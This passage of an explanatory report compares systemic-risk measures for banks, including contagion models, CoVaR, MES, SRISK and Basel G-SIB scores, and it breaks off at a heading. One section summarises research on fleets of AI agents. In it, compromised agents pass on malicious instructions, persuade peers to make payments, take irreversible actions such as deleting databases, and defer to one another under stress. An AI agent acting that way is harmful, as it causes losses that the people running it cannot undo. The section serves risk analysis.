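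To run these models on actual banks, researchers need to know how much each bank owes each of the others. Supervisors often know only how much each bank has lent to and borrowed from all the others in total. Researchers usually fill the gap by assuming that the loans are spread as evenly as those totals allow. If one bank accounts for 10% of all borrowing between banks and another for 20% of all lending between them, researchers assume that the loan from the second to the first makes up 2% of all interbank loans.

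Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2006) had records of most loans between Austrian banks and estimated the rest in this way. They then simulated losses across the whole system and found that similar portfolios were a bigger source of systemic risk than contagion. Defaults rarely set off further defaults, although in the worst simulations they brought down a large part of the system. Upper (2011) compared such studies from several countries and concluded that contagious defaults were unlikely but could not be ruled out.

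The method used to fill in missing loans may have helped to produce these reassuring results. Mistrulli (2011) compared actual loans between Italian banks with the estimates that the even-spreading method would have given. The estimated network had too many links because the method didn't capture the central role of a few large banks. In simulations, the method usually understated the severity of contagion, though this could change if creditors recovered very little from failed banks. Spreading losses across many banks makes them easier to absorb, as in Allen and Gale's complete network.

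Glasserman and Young's *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* (2015) avoids this problem because its method does not need a map of the loans. Imagine a mortgage company with capital of 5 that owes nearly all its debts to a bank, which also has capital of 5. The company fails if it loses more than 5, but the bank fails too only if the company loses more than 10. If the chance of losing more than 5 is 1%, the chance of losing more than 10 is below 0.01% under the paper's loss distributions. If the bank also has a 1% chance of failing from its own bad loans, the two are less likely to fail through contagion than by coincidence. In the working-paper version, contagion is "weak" when it is no more likely than such a coincidence.

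They also calculated a limit on how much the links can add to losses across the system. They compared the system with an imaginary one in which each bank has the same capital but no links to other banks. If all banks are alike, the links increase expected losses by at most

δ / (1 − β)

where δ is the probability that a bank fails because of its own losses, and β is the largest share of any bank's debts that it owes to other financial institutions. Using data on 90 large European banks, Glasserman and Young estimated that these shares ranged from 2% to 43%, with a median of 12%. If δ is 1% and β is 43%, the links increase expected losses by less than 2%. The figure is so low because banks owe most of their money to depositors and others outside the financial system, so most of each loss leaves the network at every step. It does not disappear, of course, since somebody outside has to bear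 it. The limit holds even if the banks' initial losses are correlated.

This is good evidence that chains of default add little on average in normal times, but weaker evidence about crises. When banks have taken too much risk, δ may be far above 1%, and at 20% the same formula implies that the links could add up to 35%. The calculation also concerns expected losses, and a cascade that happens once in a century contributes little to an average even if it ruins the economy. Contagion is also more likely to matter if the first bank to fail is large compared with its creditors, has borrowed heavily relative to its capital, and owes much of that debt to other financial firms.

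Bankruptcy costs loosen the limit further. At the 25 largest American banks that failed from 1986 to 2007, legal and administrative costs had a median of 5.69% of assets and a maximum of 13.19%. For a bank with assets of €90 million and debts of €100 million, the median cost would be about €5 million, or half the €10 million gap. If costs were always half the gap, the limit in the example would rise from under 2% to almost 3%. If they exceeded about 1.3 times the gap, the formula would no longer give any limit, and losses could grow as they passed from bank to bank.

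### What forced sales add

These calculations track only losses from missed payments. Models of forced sales add losses from falling prices, and their results are much less reassuring. In the model by Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin (2005), which Glasserman and Young describe, every bank holds cash, claims on other banks, and some amount of the same hard-to-sell asset. A capital requirement forces banks that suffer losses to sell the asset, which lowers its price and forces further sales. This continues until prices and capital are consistent again, by which time some banks may have failed.

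The bank described at the start, which lost €2 million and had to sell €23 million of its loans, illustrates the first step. Suppose a second bank has €100 million of the same loans, capital of €8 million, and no bad debts. If the first bank's sales lower the price by 1%, the second bank loses €1 million. Its remaining capital of €7 million supports only €87.5 million of loans, so it has to sell €11.5 million of its loans, which are now worth €99 million.

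Several episodes from 2007 and 2008 fit this account better than they fit a chain of defaults. In August 2007 some hedge funds that traded by mathematical rules needed cash and sold their American shares. Other funds with similar holdings suffered large losses within days, although the original problem had not come from the stock market. In 2008 the insurer AIG ran out of money after guaranteeing banks against losses on mortgages. In most cases the losses had not yet reached the point at which AIG would have to pay, but the guarantees became more valuable as mortgages deteriorated, which entitled the banks to demand collateral. The failure of Lehman Brothers directly caused a loss at one large money-market fund, but investors then rushed to withdraw money from other funds that held no Lehman debt.

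The network studies show only that contagion through unpaid debts, where a default bankrupts the creditor, is usually small. Forced sales can be much more damaging, and they spread losses among banks that hold the same assets. Both findings are reasons for a supervisor to measure common exposure. Researchers also look for joint losses directly in share prices, where tail dependence can reflect several channels.

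Crockett's warning that prudence at one bank can be ruinous when every bank does the same applies to diversification too. A bank reduces its own risk by holding a bit of everything, but if every bank does so, they all end up with much the same portfolio. Even in theory, though, diversity between portfolios is not always an advantage. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi modelled investment firms that choose their holdings and then adjust them after a shock. When the firms had borrowed little, the network amplified shocks least if they all held the same mix. When they had borrowed heavily, it amplified shocks less if they were split into two groups with no holdings in common.

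### When agents share a model

Thousands of AI agents can depend on the same model and exchange data with one another, although they have no balance sheets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the banking theory to such agents. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they describe the work as preliminary and the views as their own. They call a population of agents a fleet. Their examples include agents that write and deploy software, sort hospital patients by urgency, or move money.

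The mistakes of a company's agents do not average out if the agents all use one model and a fault in it makes them fail in the same week. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a fault in any given week, that it causes a harm of 100 per agent, and that there is no harm in other weeks. The average weekly harm is then 1 per agent. The 95% expected shortfall is the average harm in the worst five weeks out of every hundred. The harm per agent is 100 in one of those weeks and zero in the other four, so the expected shortfall is 20 per agent, whether the company runs ten agents or ten million.

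If each agent instead had its own independent 1% chance of failing, the expected shortfall of the fleet's average harm would be about 1.7 with a thousand agents and 1.02 with a million. For a large fleet with a shared fault, Nagaraj and Lee prove that it approaches

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

where M is the harm per agent from the shared fault, p is its probability, τ is the confidence level (here 0.95), and μ is the average harm from the agents' separate mistakes. The example sets μ to zero. The formula holds if p is no greater than 1 − τ.

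The mathematics is the same as in the credit-risk model behind bank capital rules, with agents in place of borrowers. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that a single event can hit every agent at once, and it is hard to dispute if that assumption holds. But the theorem does not show how likely such an event is, what fraction of the agents it would affect, or whether models from different companies share faults. Researchers have to establish the last of these by experiment.

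The choice of measure matters here too. Suppose the company divided its agents equally among five models, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault. The 95% expected shortfall would still be 20, because every week with a fault would still fall within the worst 5%. Yet a typical bad week would affect a fifth of the agents instead of all of them, and expected shortfall over the worst 1% of weeks would drop from 100 to about 22. A regulator that used only the 95% figure would conclude that the four extra models had not reduced the risk.

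In a related result, Nagaraj and Lee find that reviewing agents' actions afterwards does not reduce the risk of harm that nobody can undo, such as a deleted database or an irrevocable payment. To reduce that risk, a company has to remove the agents' ability to take the action or reduce the share of agents exposed to the common fault. The conclusion about reviews follows directly from the assumption that they come too late, so it would not apply to a check that held up a payment until someone approved it.

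### How far a compromise spreads

Their model of contagion comes from the study of epidemics. Each agent has random links to others, for example through shared passwords or tools, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with a fixed probability. The branching ratio, β, is the average number of links multiplied by that probability. With ten links per agent and a 20% chance of transmission along each, β is 2. This β is unrelated to the one in the formula for banks.

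If the ratio is below 1, each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. Above 1, it can reach a large share of the fleet, S, given by

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The last term is the share of agents that escape because no link has passed the problem to them. With a ratio of 2, S is about 80%. With these figures, an outbreak that starts at a single random agent dies out early about one time in five and otherwise reaches about 80% of the fleet.

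Dividing the fleet into four groups with no links between them limits the damage to 20% of the fleet. The ratio inside each group is still 2, so an outbreak still reaches 80% of the group where it starts. The limit holds only if the outbreak starts in only one group. An attacker who can compromise an agent in each of the four groups could again reach 80% of the fleet. The division therefore protects better against accidents than against a determined attacker.

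In Nagaraj and Lee's model, more links between agents always make an outbreak worse. Extra links can help in the banking models because a defaulting bank's creditors divide a fixed loss, so more creditors means smaller shares, which capital can absorb. A malicious instruction does not become weaker when an agent sends it to more recipients. The chance of transmission along each link stays the same however many links there are, and an agent has no capital to absorb part of the harm. The banking result that dense networks spread large shocks therefore carries over, but the result that they absorb small ones does not.

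The agents can also persuade one another. A compromised agent might ask another to make a payment, and the second agent would use its own legitimate permissions to do so. Nagaraj and Lee add a second set of links for messages, with its own branching ratio. If the ratio is 0.8 for technical links and 0.4 for messages, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. A security team that had checked only the technical links would have considered the fleet safe. The example assumes that a persuaded agent can then spread the problem through technical links as well. If it can only pass on the message, a large outbreak requires at least one of the two ratios to exceed 1, and the fleet in the example would be safe.

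Whichever version applies, isolating passwords and tools is not enough if agents in different groups can still write to one another. If the ratio for messages alone is above 1, an outbreak can spread through the whole fleet even if the company has carefully separated its technical systems.

The threshold also depends on the shape of the network. Nagaraj and Lee assume that links form at random, so most agents have a similar number of them. They expect other networks to have a threshold too, but not at exactly the same value. If agents' links resemble those of German banks, with a few hubs that connect everyone else, problems could spread at a lower average number of links than the formula gives.

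### Agents that defer to one another

The last result concerns agents that run on different models. Suppose each agent adjusts its behaviour to that of the others, so that its harm equals the harm from its own mistakes plus a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers. The fleet's average harm is then 1 / (1 − λ) times what it would be without this adjustment, so it doubles if λ is 0.5. The adjustment raises the ordinary level of harm and magnifies any shock that the agents share, but it does not by itself make large fleets prone to joint failure, because the agents' separate mistakes still average out.

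The outcome changes if agents defer more under stress, perhaps because they have little time or poor information. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the average harm from an agent's own mistakes is 0.15. For 97% of the time, deference (λ) is 0.1 and the fleet's average harm is about 0.17. In the other 3%, λ rises to 0.6 and average harm to about 0.38. The mean over all periods is 0.173, but the 95% expected shortfall is 0.292, regardless of fleet size. Although no two agents in this example share a model, a prompt or a tool, their bad outcomes coincide more often because they all defer more to one another during the same periods.

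Dividing the agents into groups that do not interact would help, but using different models would not, because the agents already use different ones. With 16 groups, the gap between expected shortfall and the mean shrinks from 0.119 to 0.023. But grouping works only if stress hits each group independently, and a market panic or a widespread network failure would hit them all at once. The agents therefore share an exposure to the conditions in which they work, even though their models differ.

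This result depends on the assumption that λ rises under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models without special instructions copied others less often than human finance professionals had. The models copied somewhat more often when instructed to maximise profit. Neither finding settles whether models defer more when conditions are bad. Nagaraj and Lee suggest repeating the experiments with tighter time limits, conflicting evidence or higher penalties for being wrong alone. If λ did not change under stress, this result would disappear and only the multiplier would remain.

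### The missing numbers

Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration rather than taking them from real deployments. Their simulations agree closely with their formulas, but both rest on the same assumptions, so the agreement can only confirm the algebra. The most important quantities are also the hardest to estimate. A company may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none, which is too few to estimate the probability of another. Bank researchers could at least test their theories on balance sheets, even if they had to guess some of the loans.

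A record of joint failures would not be enough to tell the three explanations apart. If many agents fail in the same week, they may share a fault, they may have infected one another, or they may have started copying one another under stress. To find out which, a company could change which of its agents are allowed to exchange messages and see whether joint failures become less common. It can do this within its own fleet because it controls the permissions. Testing this between companies is much harder, because no single provider or customer sees enough of the connections to calculate the branching ratio for the whole network.

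## Market data: measuring which banks fail together

A bank's share price falls when its borrowers default, its mortgages lose value or its lenders pull their money out, because each of these makes the bank worth less to its owners. If two banks' shares tend to crash on the same days, investors probably expect the banks to get into trouble together. Researchers can find this out from public prices, without knowing who has lent what to whom. Economists have used these prices to estimate how much each bank would contribute to a crisis or suffer in one. Their measures identified several of the most vulnerable firms before 2008. The measures have been much less reliable as warnings that a crisis is near, and estimation error makes even their rankings of banks doubtful.

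### Why correlation is a poor guide to crashes

Correlation, the usual measure of how closely two shares move together, combines ordinary days and days of severe losses in a single number. Two pairs of banks can therefore have the same correlation even though one pair's shares crash together far more often.

Tail dependence concerns only the terrible days. Take bank A's worst 1% of days and count the share of them on which bank B also had one of its own worst 1%. Then do the same for the worst 0.1%, the worst 0.01% and so on. The coefficient of tail dependence, λ, is the value that this share approaches:

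λ = lim (q → 0) P(B has one of its worst q days | A has one of its worst q days)

where q is the fraction of days that count as worst.

To calculate λ, we need to assume how the two banks' losses are related. Statisticians describe this relationship with a copula, a function that links the two banks' losses, and they model the riskiness of each bank separately. The Gaussian copula takes its pattern from the normal distribution, or bell curve. The Student t copula has an extra parameter, called degrees of freedom, and extreme losses coincide more often when it is low. We can produce the t pattern by drawing two correlated numbers from bell curves and multiplying both by the same random factor. When that factor is large, both results tend to be extreme, much as a panic enlarges every bank's price movements at once.

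With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that B has an extreme day when A has one is as follows:

| Days that count as extreme | Gaussian copula | Student t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit (λ) | 0% | 25% |

Under the Gaussian copula, λ is zero for any correlation below 1, even 0.95. For a Student t copula with ν degrees of freedom and correlation ρ, it is

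λ = 2 × F(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)))

where F(x) is the probability that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom falls below x. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, x is −1.29, F(x) is about 12.7%, and λ is about 0.25. Even two banks with a correlation of zero would have a λ of about 0.08.

The choice of copula affected how securities were priced before 2008. Banks pooled loans and sold claims on the pool in layers. The top layer lost money only if many borrowers defaulted, so its value depended on how likely they were to default together. Dealers commonly used a Gaussian copula to estimate this. Suppose a security loses money only if two loans both default, each loan has a 0.1% chance of defaulting, and the correlation is 0.5. The chance of a loss is about one in 18,000 under the Gaussian copula and one in 3,800 under the t copula. If the t copula were correct, a dealer using the Gaussian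 copula would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true level. There were other mistakes too. A Gaussian copula with a higher correlation would also have produced more joint defaults, and many estimates of default rates came from years when house prices were rising.

Researchers can't easily tell from share prices which copula is right. In 1,000 trading days, or about four years, each bank's worst 1% is ten days. On average, the two banks would share 1.3 of those days under the Gaussian copula and 2.9 under the t copula. A researcher who found two shared days could not tell which copula was right.

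### The system when one bank is in distress

Ten days before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the first version of a paper that applied conditional probabilities of this kind to the whole financial system. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, calculate the system's value-at-risk for weeks in which a particular bank is doing badly. "Co" stands for conditional:

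CoVaR = the system's value-at-risk, given that the bank's loss equals its own value-at-risk

ΔCoVaR = this CoVaR − the system's value-at-risk, given that the bank has a median week

They estimate both with quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen percentile of the data, where ordinary regression fits the average. If the slope of the line for the system's 99th-percentile loss is β, then

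ΔCoVaR = β × (the bank's 99% value-at-risk − its median loss)

Suppose β is 0.4 and a bank's shares lose 12% in a one-in-a-hundred week and nothing in a median week. ΔCoVaR is then 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 percentage points. If the system's value-at-risk is 5% when the bank has a median week, it is 9.8% when the bank is in distress.

Adrian and Brunnermeier applied the method to weekly share prices of 1,823 American banks, brokers, insurers and property companies from 1971 to mid-2013. Firms that were larger, had more leverage, relied more on short-term funding for long-term assets, and had higher share valuations tended to have a higher ΔCoVaR later.

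ΔCoVaR, expressed as a percentage, does not depend on a bank's size. If a large bank split into a hundred identical small ones, each would have the same ΔCoVaR as the original. Adrian and Brunnermeier consider this an advantage, because small banks that hold the same assets can be "systemic as a herd". For example, a hundred small banks with mortgages in the same region would all score highly, even though none could cause a crisis alone. To compare banks of different sizes, one multiplies ΔCoVaR by each bank's market value.

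A bank in the herd can have a high ΔCoVaR without causing trouble for others, because the measure covers both spillovers and common exposure. Adrian and Brunnermeier state explicitly that it is not causal.

If losses followed a bell curve, the calculation would simplify to

ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × the system's volatility × the correlation between the bank and the system

at the 99% level. A ranking of banks by ΔCoVaR would then be the same as a ranking by correlation. The bank's own volatility has dropped out of the formula, so a bank whose shares swing wildly would tie with a placid one that had the same correlation. The measure is therefore only worth the trouble if it captures something about extreme losses that the bell curve leaves out.

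ΔCoVaR is low in a boom, like the other indicators Crockett complained about, so Adrian and Brunnermeier forecast its later values from balance sheets and market conditions. The forecast made with data through 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the differences in ΔCoVaR between firms during the crisis. They still advise regulators not to use ΔCoVaR as an explicit target or base taxes on it.

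### The bank when the market falls

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, reverse the condition. Their marginal expected shortfall (MES) is a bank's average loss on the worst 5% of days for the stock market:

MES = −E(the bank's return | the market has one of its worst 5% of days)

With a year of daily prices, this means averaging about a dozen numbers. The idea comes from a calculation banks do internally. A bank's expected shortfall is the weighted sum of its trading desks' average losses on the bank's worst days, so a desk's average loss on those days shows how much risk the bank would add by expanding that desk. Acharya and colleagues treat the financial system as the bank and each bank as a desk.

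A firm can rank very differently on MES and ΔCoVaR. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm whose returns depend mostly on luck with its own investments. It would probably do badly in a financial crisis, so its MES would be high. But losses on its own investments would be almost no evidence of trouble in the rest of the system, so its ΔCoVaR would be low.

Acharya and colleagues calculated MES for 102 large American financial firms over the year to June 2007 and compared it with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Shares in the average firm fell 46%, and firms with a higher MES generally lost more. Volatility and expected shortfall, which measure each firm in isolation, explained almost none of the differences. Beta, the standard measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, explained less than 4%. Leverage explained about four times as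 much as MES. CB Richard Ellis, a property company, had the fifth-highest MES but little debt, and survived. The mortgage company Freddie Mac was only 61st by MES, but its assets were 21 times its equity, and the government took control of it in September 2008.

They also compared MES with the Federal Reserve's stress test of the 19 largest American banks in early 2009, which required ten of them to raise a total of $74.6 billion. The correlation between a bank's MES and its shortfall, as a share of its core capital, was about 0.6. This is impressive because MES is simple to calculate, whereas bank examiners had spent two months on the stress test. But the MES figures came from the year to March 2009, when investors already knew which banks were in trouble. MES from the year to September 2008 was still a significant predictor but explained considerably less.

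### From a market fall to missing capital

Since leverage matters so much, Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, include it in the measure from the start. SRISK is the capital a firm would be expected to lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − LRMES)

D is the firm's debt, W is the market value of its shares, and k is the fraction of its assets that it needs to hold as capital, which Brownlees and Engle set at 8%. LRMES, or long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of its share value that the firm would lose in the crisis.

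Take a bank with debt of 900 and equity of 100, whose shares would fall by 40%:

SRISK = 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.6 = 72 − 55.2 = 16.8

The bank's equity falls to 60 while it still owes 900, so its assets are worth 960. The 8% requirement is then 76.8, which leaves a shortfall of 16.8. If equity fell by less than about 22%, there would be no shortfall. With a 10% requirement, the shortfall would be 36, so the amount depends heavily on the requirement the researcher chooses. The ranking of banks depends on it less. When Brownlees and Engle raised the requirement, k, to 10%, the top positions were fairly stable, but firms near the bottom moved around a good deal.

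The 40% in the example has to come from a model because too few months on record are bad enough to average. Brownlees and Engle define a crisis as a fall of more than 10% in the stock market within a month. They model daily changes in the volatility of the firm and the market and in the correlation between them. They then simulate many possible months by reshuffling past shocks, keep those in which the market falls by more than 10%, and average the firm's losses in those months.

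For early 2005, this procedure ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the largest contributors to the system's total shortfall. All five played important parts in the crisis more than two years later. But Citigroup and the insurer AIG appeared adequately capitalised until July 2007, and both then needed rescuing. SRISK excludes off-balance-sheet commitments, which may partly explain why it missed AIG's mortgage guarantees. The total shortfall also provided little warning. It stayed near $100 billion from January 2005 to July 2007, began to rise when losses on subprime mortgages were already becoming apparent, and peaked at about $800 billion after Lehman failed.

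Brownlees and Engle also tested whether SRISK in March 2008 could predict how much support 95 firms would later draw from the Federal Reserve. Forty of the firms drew support. A model with each firm's industry, size, volatility and recent loss of share value explained 18.2% of the variation, and adding SRISK raised this to 21.5%. The improvement is real but small, and the support a firm drew is an imperfect measure of what it needed.

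Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Migueis and Jiron (2020), later found a flaw in the definition. Suppose a bank would have a capital shortfall of 20 in half of all crises and a surplus of 20 in the other half. Its SRISK is zero, because the surpluses cancel the shortfalls. But a government that rescued it would pay 20 half the time and receive nothing otherwise, for an expected cost of 10. Their paper, *SRISKv2*, therefore counts a surplus as zero. JPMorgan Chase's original SRISK was zero for much of the period from summer 2005 to summer 2007, while the corrected figure was between $10 billion and $20 billion. The bank received $25 billion from the government during the financial crisis that followed. In July 2019, the original SRISK was zero for four of the seven large banks in the paper, including the two largest in the country, while the corrected figure was above zero for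 all seven.

### Tests on other crises

Economists proposed many of these measures after 2008, when they already knew which firms had failed, so success in explaining that crisis is weak evidence. In *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015) tested whether high readings on 19 measures meant worse prospects for the American economy, using data from 1946 to 2011. They also tested ten measures for Britain and for four large euro-area countries over shorter periods. They used each measure to forecast the 20th percentile of the next quarter's shock to industrial production, a level that the actual shock should fall below one time in five. They compared the errors with those from always using the historical 20th percentile.

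CoVaR and MES were both statistically significant when fitted to the whole period. A fairer test uses only data that a forecaster would have had at the time. For the United States from 1950, CoVaR then reduced the forecast error by 1.4%, which was not significant, while ΔCoVaR and MES increased it slightly. CoVaR reduced the error significantly in Britain (by 6.6%) and the euro area (by 4.9%), but MES was not significant in either. Only two measures were significant for every region and starting date, and neither shows which banks would fail together. They are the average volatility of large financial firms' shares and CatFin, a value-at-risk for the financial sector as a whole.

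Combining the measures could help if done carefully. When Giglio and colleagues put all 19 into one regression, it appeared to reduce errors by 33% over the whole period. Used to forecast from 1950 onward, the regression increased errors by 58%, because it had fitted chance patterns in the past data. An index that weighted each measure by how well it had predicted bad outcomes reduced errors by 6% to 15% in the United States, depending on the starting date. In Britain and the euro area, the reductions were 1% to 5% and not statistically significant.

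*Back to the Future*, by Brownlees and three co-authors, tests the measures on share prices and balance sheets of New York banks from before 1933, when the United States had no federal deposit insurance. Over eight panics, CoVaR and SRISK helped to identify the banks that mattered most up to six months ahead, beyond what ordinary risk measures showed. The system-wide totals were only somewhat effective at predicting when a panic would come. These results are probably the best evidence for the measures, because nobody designed them with those panics in mind.

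### Ranking banks without dating crises

Defenders of MES and SRISK can reply that Giglio and colleagues set the wrong test, because the measures estimate what a bank would lose if the market fell sharply, not whether it will fall. Brownlees and Engle add that the American data from 1946 to 2011 contain only three financial crises by their count, so it would be surprising if measures of systemic risk had predicted much. They also point out that Giglio and colleagues tested MES but not SRISK. However, Brownlees and Engle themselves present increases in total SRISK as an early warning of falling production and rising unemployment. Their test of that claim covered 2003 to 2012, a decade dominated by a single crisis.

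Successful intervention can also make a measure look less accurate than it is. Giglio and colleagues found that high readings tended to precede large cuts in the Federal Reserve's interest rate. If a cut prevents a recession, the warning that prompted it will look like a false alarm in the data.

*Can we prove a bank guilty of creating systemic risk?* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016) challenges the rankings themselves, and none of the above answers that challenge. The paper argues that because extra capital is costly for a bank, a regulator should ideally be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the bank creates systemic risk before requiring it to hold more. It evaluates two leading models and concludes that estimation error alone prevents anyone from reliably identifying the riskiest banks.

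A 99% CoVaR takes much longer to check directly than a 99% value-at-risk. If a bank's value-at-risk is right, its losses should exceed that figure on one day in a hundred, which a supervisor can check within a few years. To check the CoVaR, the supervisor must wait for one of the bank's worst 1% of days and then see whether the system's loss exceeds the forecast. That should happen on 1% of those days, or one trading day in 10,000, which is about once in forty years. Many researchers choose a less extreme threshold, but then they learn less about crises.

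How strong the evidence must be is open to dispute. Supervisors routinely act on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction, and the public bears the cost when banks hold too little capital. But the objection is serious if a supervisor wants to use the scores to set one bank's capital requirement higher than another's. The scores are easier to defend as a reason to examine a bank more closely.

Later work has concentrated on checking the forecasts. *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (2021) develops formal ways to compare models of CoVaR and MES. *Systemic Risk Surveillance* (2026) covers monitoring these forecasts as new data arrive, so that a supervisor could notice a faulty model while still using it. Better checks will expose bad models sooner, but they do not increase the number of crises available for study.

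In a survey that the 2021 paper draws on, Benoit and colleagues divide the field's methods into two kinds. The first examines one source of systemic risk at a time, such as contagion or a shortage of cash, as the calculations on Austrian and Italian interbank loans did. The second consists of "global" measures, including CoVaR and MES, which can in principle pick up every source but do not identify any of them. The interbank calculations needed records that only supervisors hold, whereas anyone can compute the global measures from public data, and New York University publishes up-to-date SRISK rankings online.

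### What an AI supervisor lacks

Anyone can use public data to measure which banks fail together because many banks are listed, their shares have continuous prices, and some have been through crises. The AI Office has much less of each kind of evidence.

The lack of prices is the most serious problem. A bank's share price combines the opinions of many people who lose money if they are wrong, and it can fall before the bank fails. No such price exists for the harm an AI model might do. Some providers belong to listed companies, but their shares mainly reflect expected profits. If a model omitted the same drug allergy from patients' notes at a thousand hospitals, the company's shares might not move until the lawsuits began, and they might not move much even then if the company earned most of its money from advertising.

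A supervisor's most obvious substitute for prices is the joint failure rates of AI models, which researchers can estimate by experiment. In the formula for MES, one hospital's error rate would replace the bank's loss, and the days with the most errors across all hospitals would replace the market's worst days. The arithmetic would be the same, but the data would include only failures that someone had noticed and recorded, whereas prices also reflect what investors expect. Outsiders can do the calculation for banks, but they could not do it here unless the hospitals or the provider handed over their records.

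SRISK could not be applied to AI in this way because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, AI agents have no equivalent of capital. A provider could pay compensation from its own equity, but that would not stop the harm from reaching patients.

The number of firms is a smaller obstacle. Adrian and Brunnermeier's data cover 1,823 firms, while only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. But a great many businesses use those models, and if their error records were available, a supervisor could at least test whether customers of the same model tend to have errors on the same days.

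The history is much harder to replace. AI has had no crisis comparable to 2008 or the New York panics that could be used to test a ranking, and models do not last long enough to build up a record. Adrian and Brunnermeier excluded any firm with fewer than 260 weeks of share prices. A model released in January 2026 would not meet that standard until January 2031, by which time its provider would almost certainly have replaced it.

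## Supervisory indicators: scoring the importance of a bank or a model

Supervisors can judge a bank's importance from measures of its activities, without using share prices. Each year the Basel Committee collects the same 13 figures from the world's largest banks and turns them into a score, which determines how much extra capital each bank must hold. The scores are a reasonable guide to which banks would do the most damage worldwide if they failed. But banks have manipulated the figures, and the resulting list was of limited help in March 2023, when two very different banks collapsed within ten days. The AI Act's criteria for designating a model are similar but cruder indicators.

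### How the Basel Committee scores a bank

The method is in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of its international rules. It has five categories, each worth 20% of the score:

| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms; debts to them; securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Securities it looks after for clients; payments it handles; new shares and bonds it sells for companies; trading volume |
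| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives; assets with no observable market price; securities it holds for trading or sale |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreigners; debts to foreigners |

For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for all banks in the sample, measured in hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. The sample is the 75 largest banks, any others on the previous year's list, and any that supervisors add. The Committee averages the indicator scores within each category, giving trading volume and sales of new securities half the weight of the other two substitutability indicators. It then averages the five category scores.

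Suppose a bank's average shares are 3% for size, 2% for interconnectedness, 1.5% for substitutability, 2% for complexity and 2.5% for cross-border activity. Its score is

(300 + 200 + 150 + 200 + 250) / 5 = 220

A bank with 130 points or more is a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB. The Committee sorts G-SIBs into buckets 100 points wide, each with its own capital surcharge, set as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. The bank in the example is in the lowest bucket, from 130 to 229, and must hold an extra 1%. With ten more points it would have to hold 1.5%. Supervisors can overrule the score, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's surcharge than to raise it.

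The Committee preferred this arithmetic to statistical models of each bank's contribution to systemic risk, which it considered less robust. That choice was defensible, given the estimation errors in CoVaR and similar measures. Anyone can check the calculation, because the banks disclose their 13 figures and the Committee publishes the totals.

Like the criteria that IMF, BIS and FSB staff proposed in 2009, the score leaves out how likely a bank is to fail, so a reckless bank and a careful one with the same 13 figures get the same score. The interconnectedness category adds up how much a bank has lent to and borrowed from other financial firms, which is reasonable because simulations by Nier and colleagues suggested that amounts matter more than the number of links. But it does not record which firms these are, and none of the 13 indicators shows whether two banks hold the same assets and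 would therefore fail together.

### The list of November 2026

The Financial Stability Board published the latest list on 25 November 2026. It has the same 29 banks as in 2025, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai:

| Bucket | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
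| 2 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 1% | 16 banks, including Bank of Communications, BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG), Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, Société Générale, Standard Chartered and Wells Fargo |

Only two banks changed bucket. BNP Paribas moved up from the second to the third, and MUFG moved down from the second to the first. In the method's early years, the Basel Committee left the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing further.

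Because the scores are shares, they can change for reasons that have little to do with a bank's own conduct. If every bank doubled in size, every score would stay the same, even though bank failures could do much more damage. A bank's score can also rise because its rivals shrank or its home currency rose against the euro, since the Committee converts most figures at the year-end exchange rate. Mok (2026) reports in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* that the combined score of Chinese banks passed that of American banks for the first time this year, as the American banks' scores for size and substitutability fell. Those scores are relative to the other banks in the sample, so the falls do not necessarily mean that the American banks did less business.

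The United States also scores its largest banks with its own formula, and they must hold the higher of the two surcharges. The American formula multiplies dollar amounts by fixed coefficients, so a bank's score rises as it grows even if every other bank grows equally fast. It also replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term funding, which lenders can withdraw quickly. Six American banks now face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and Walker (2026) notes in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that reforms at the Federal Reserve could narrow the difference. The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its new surcharge rules at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

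### Shrinking for the end of the year

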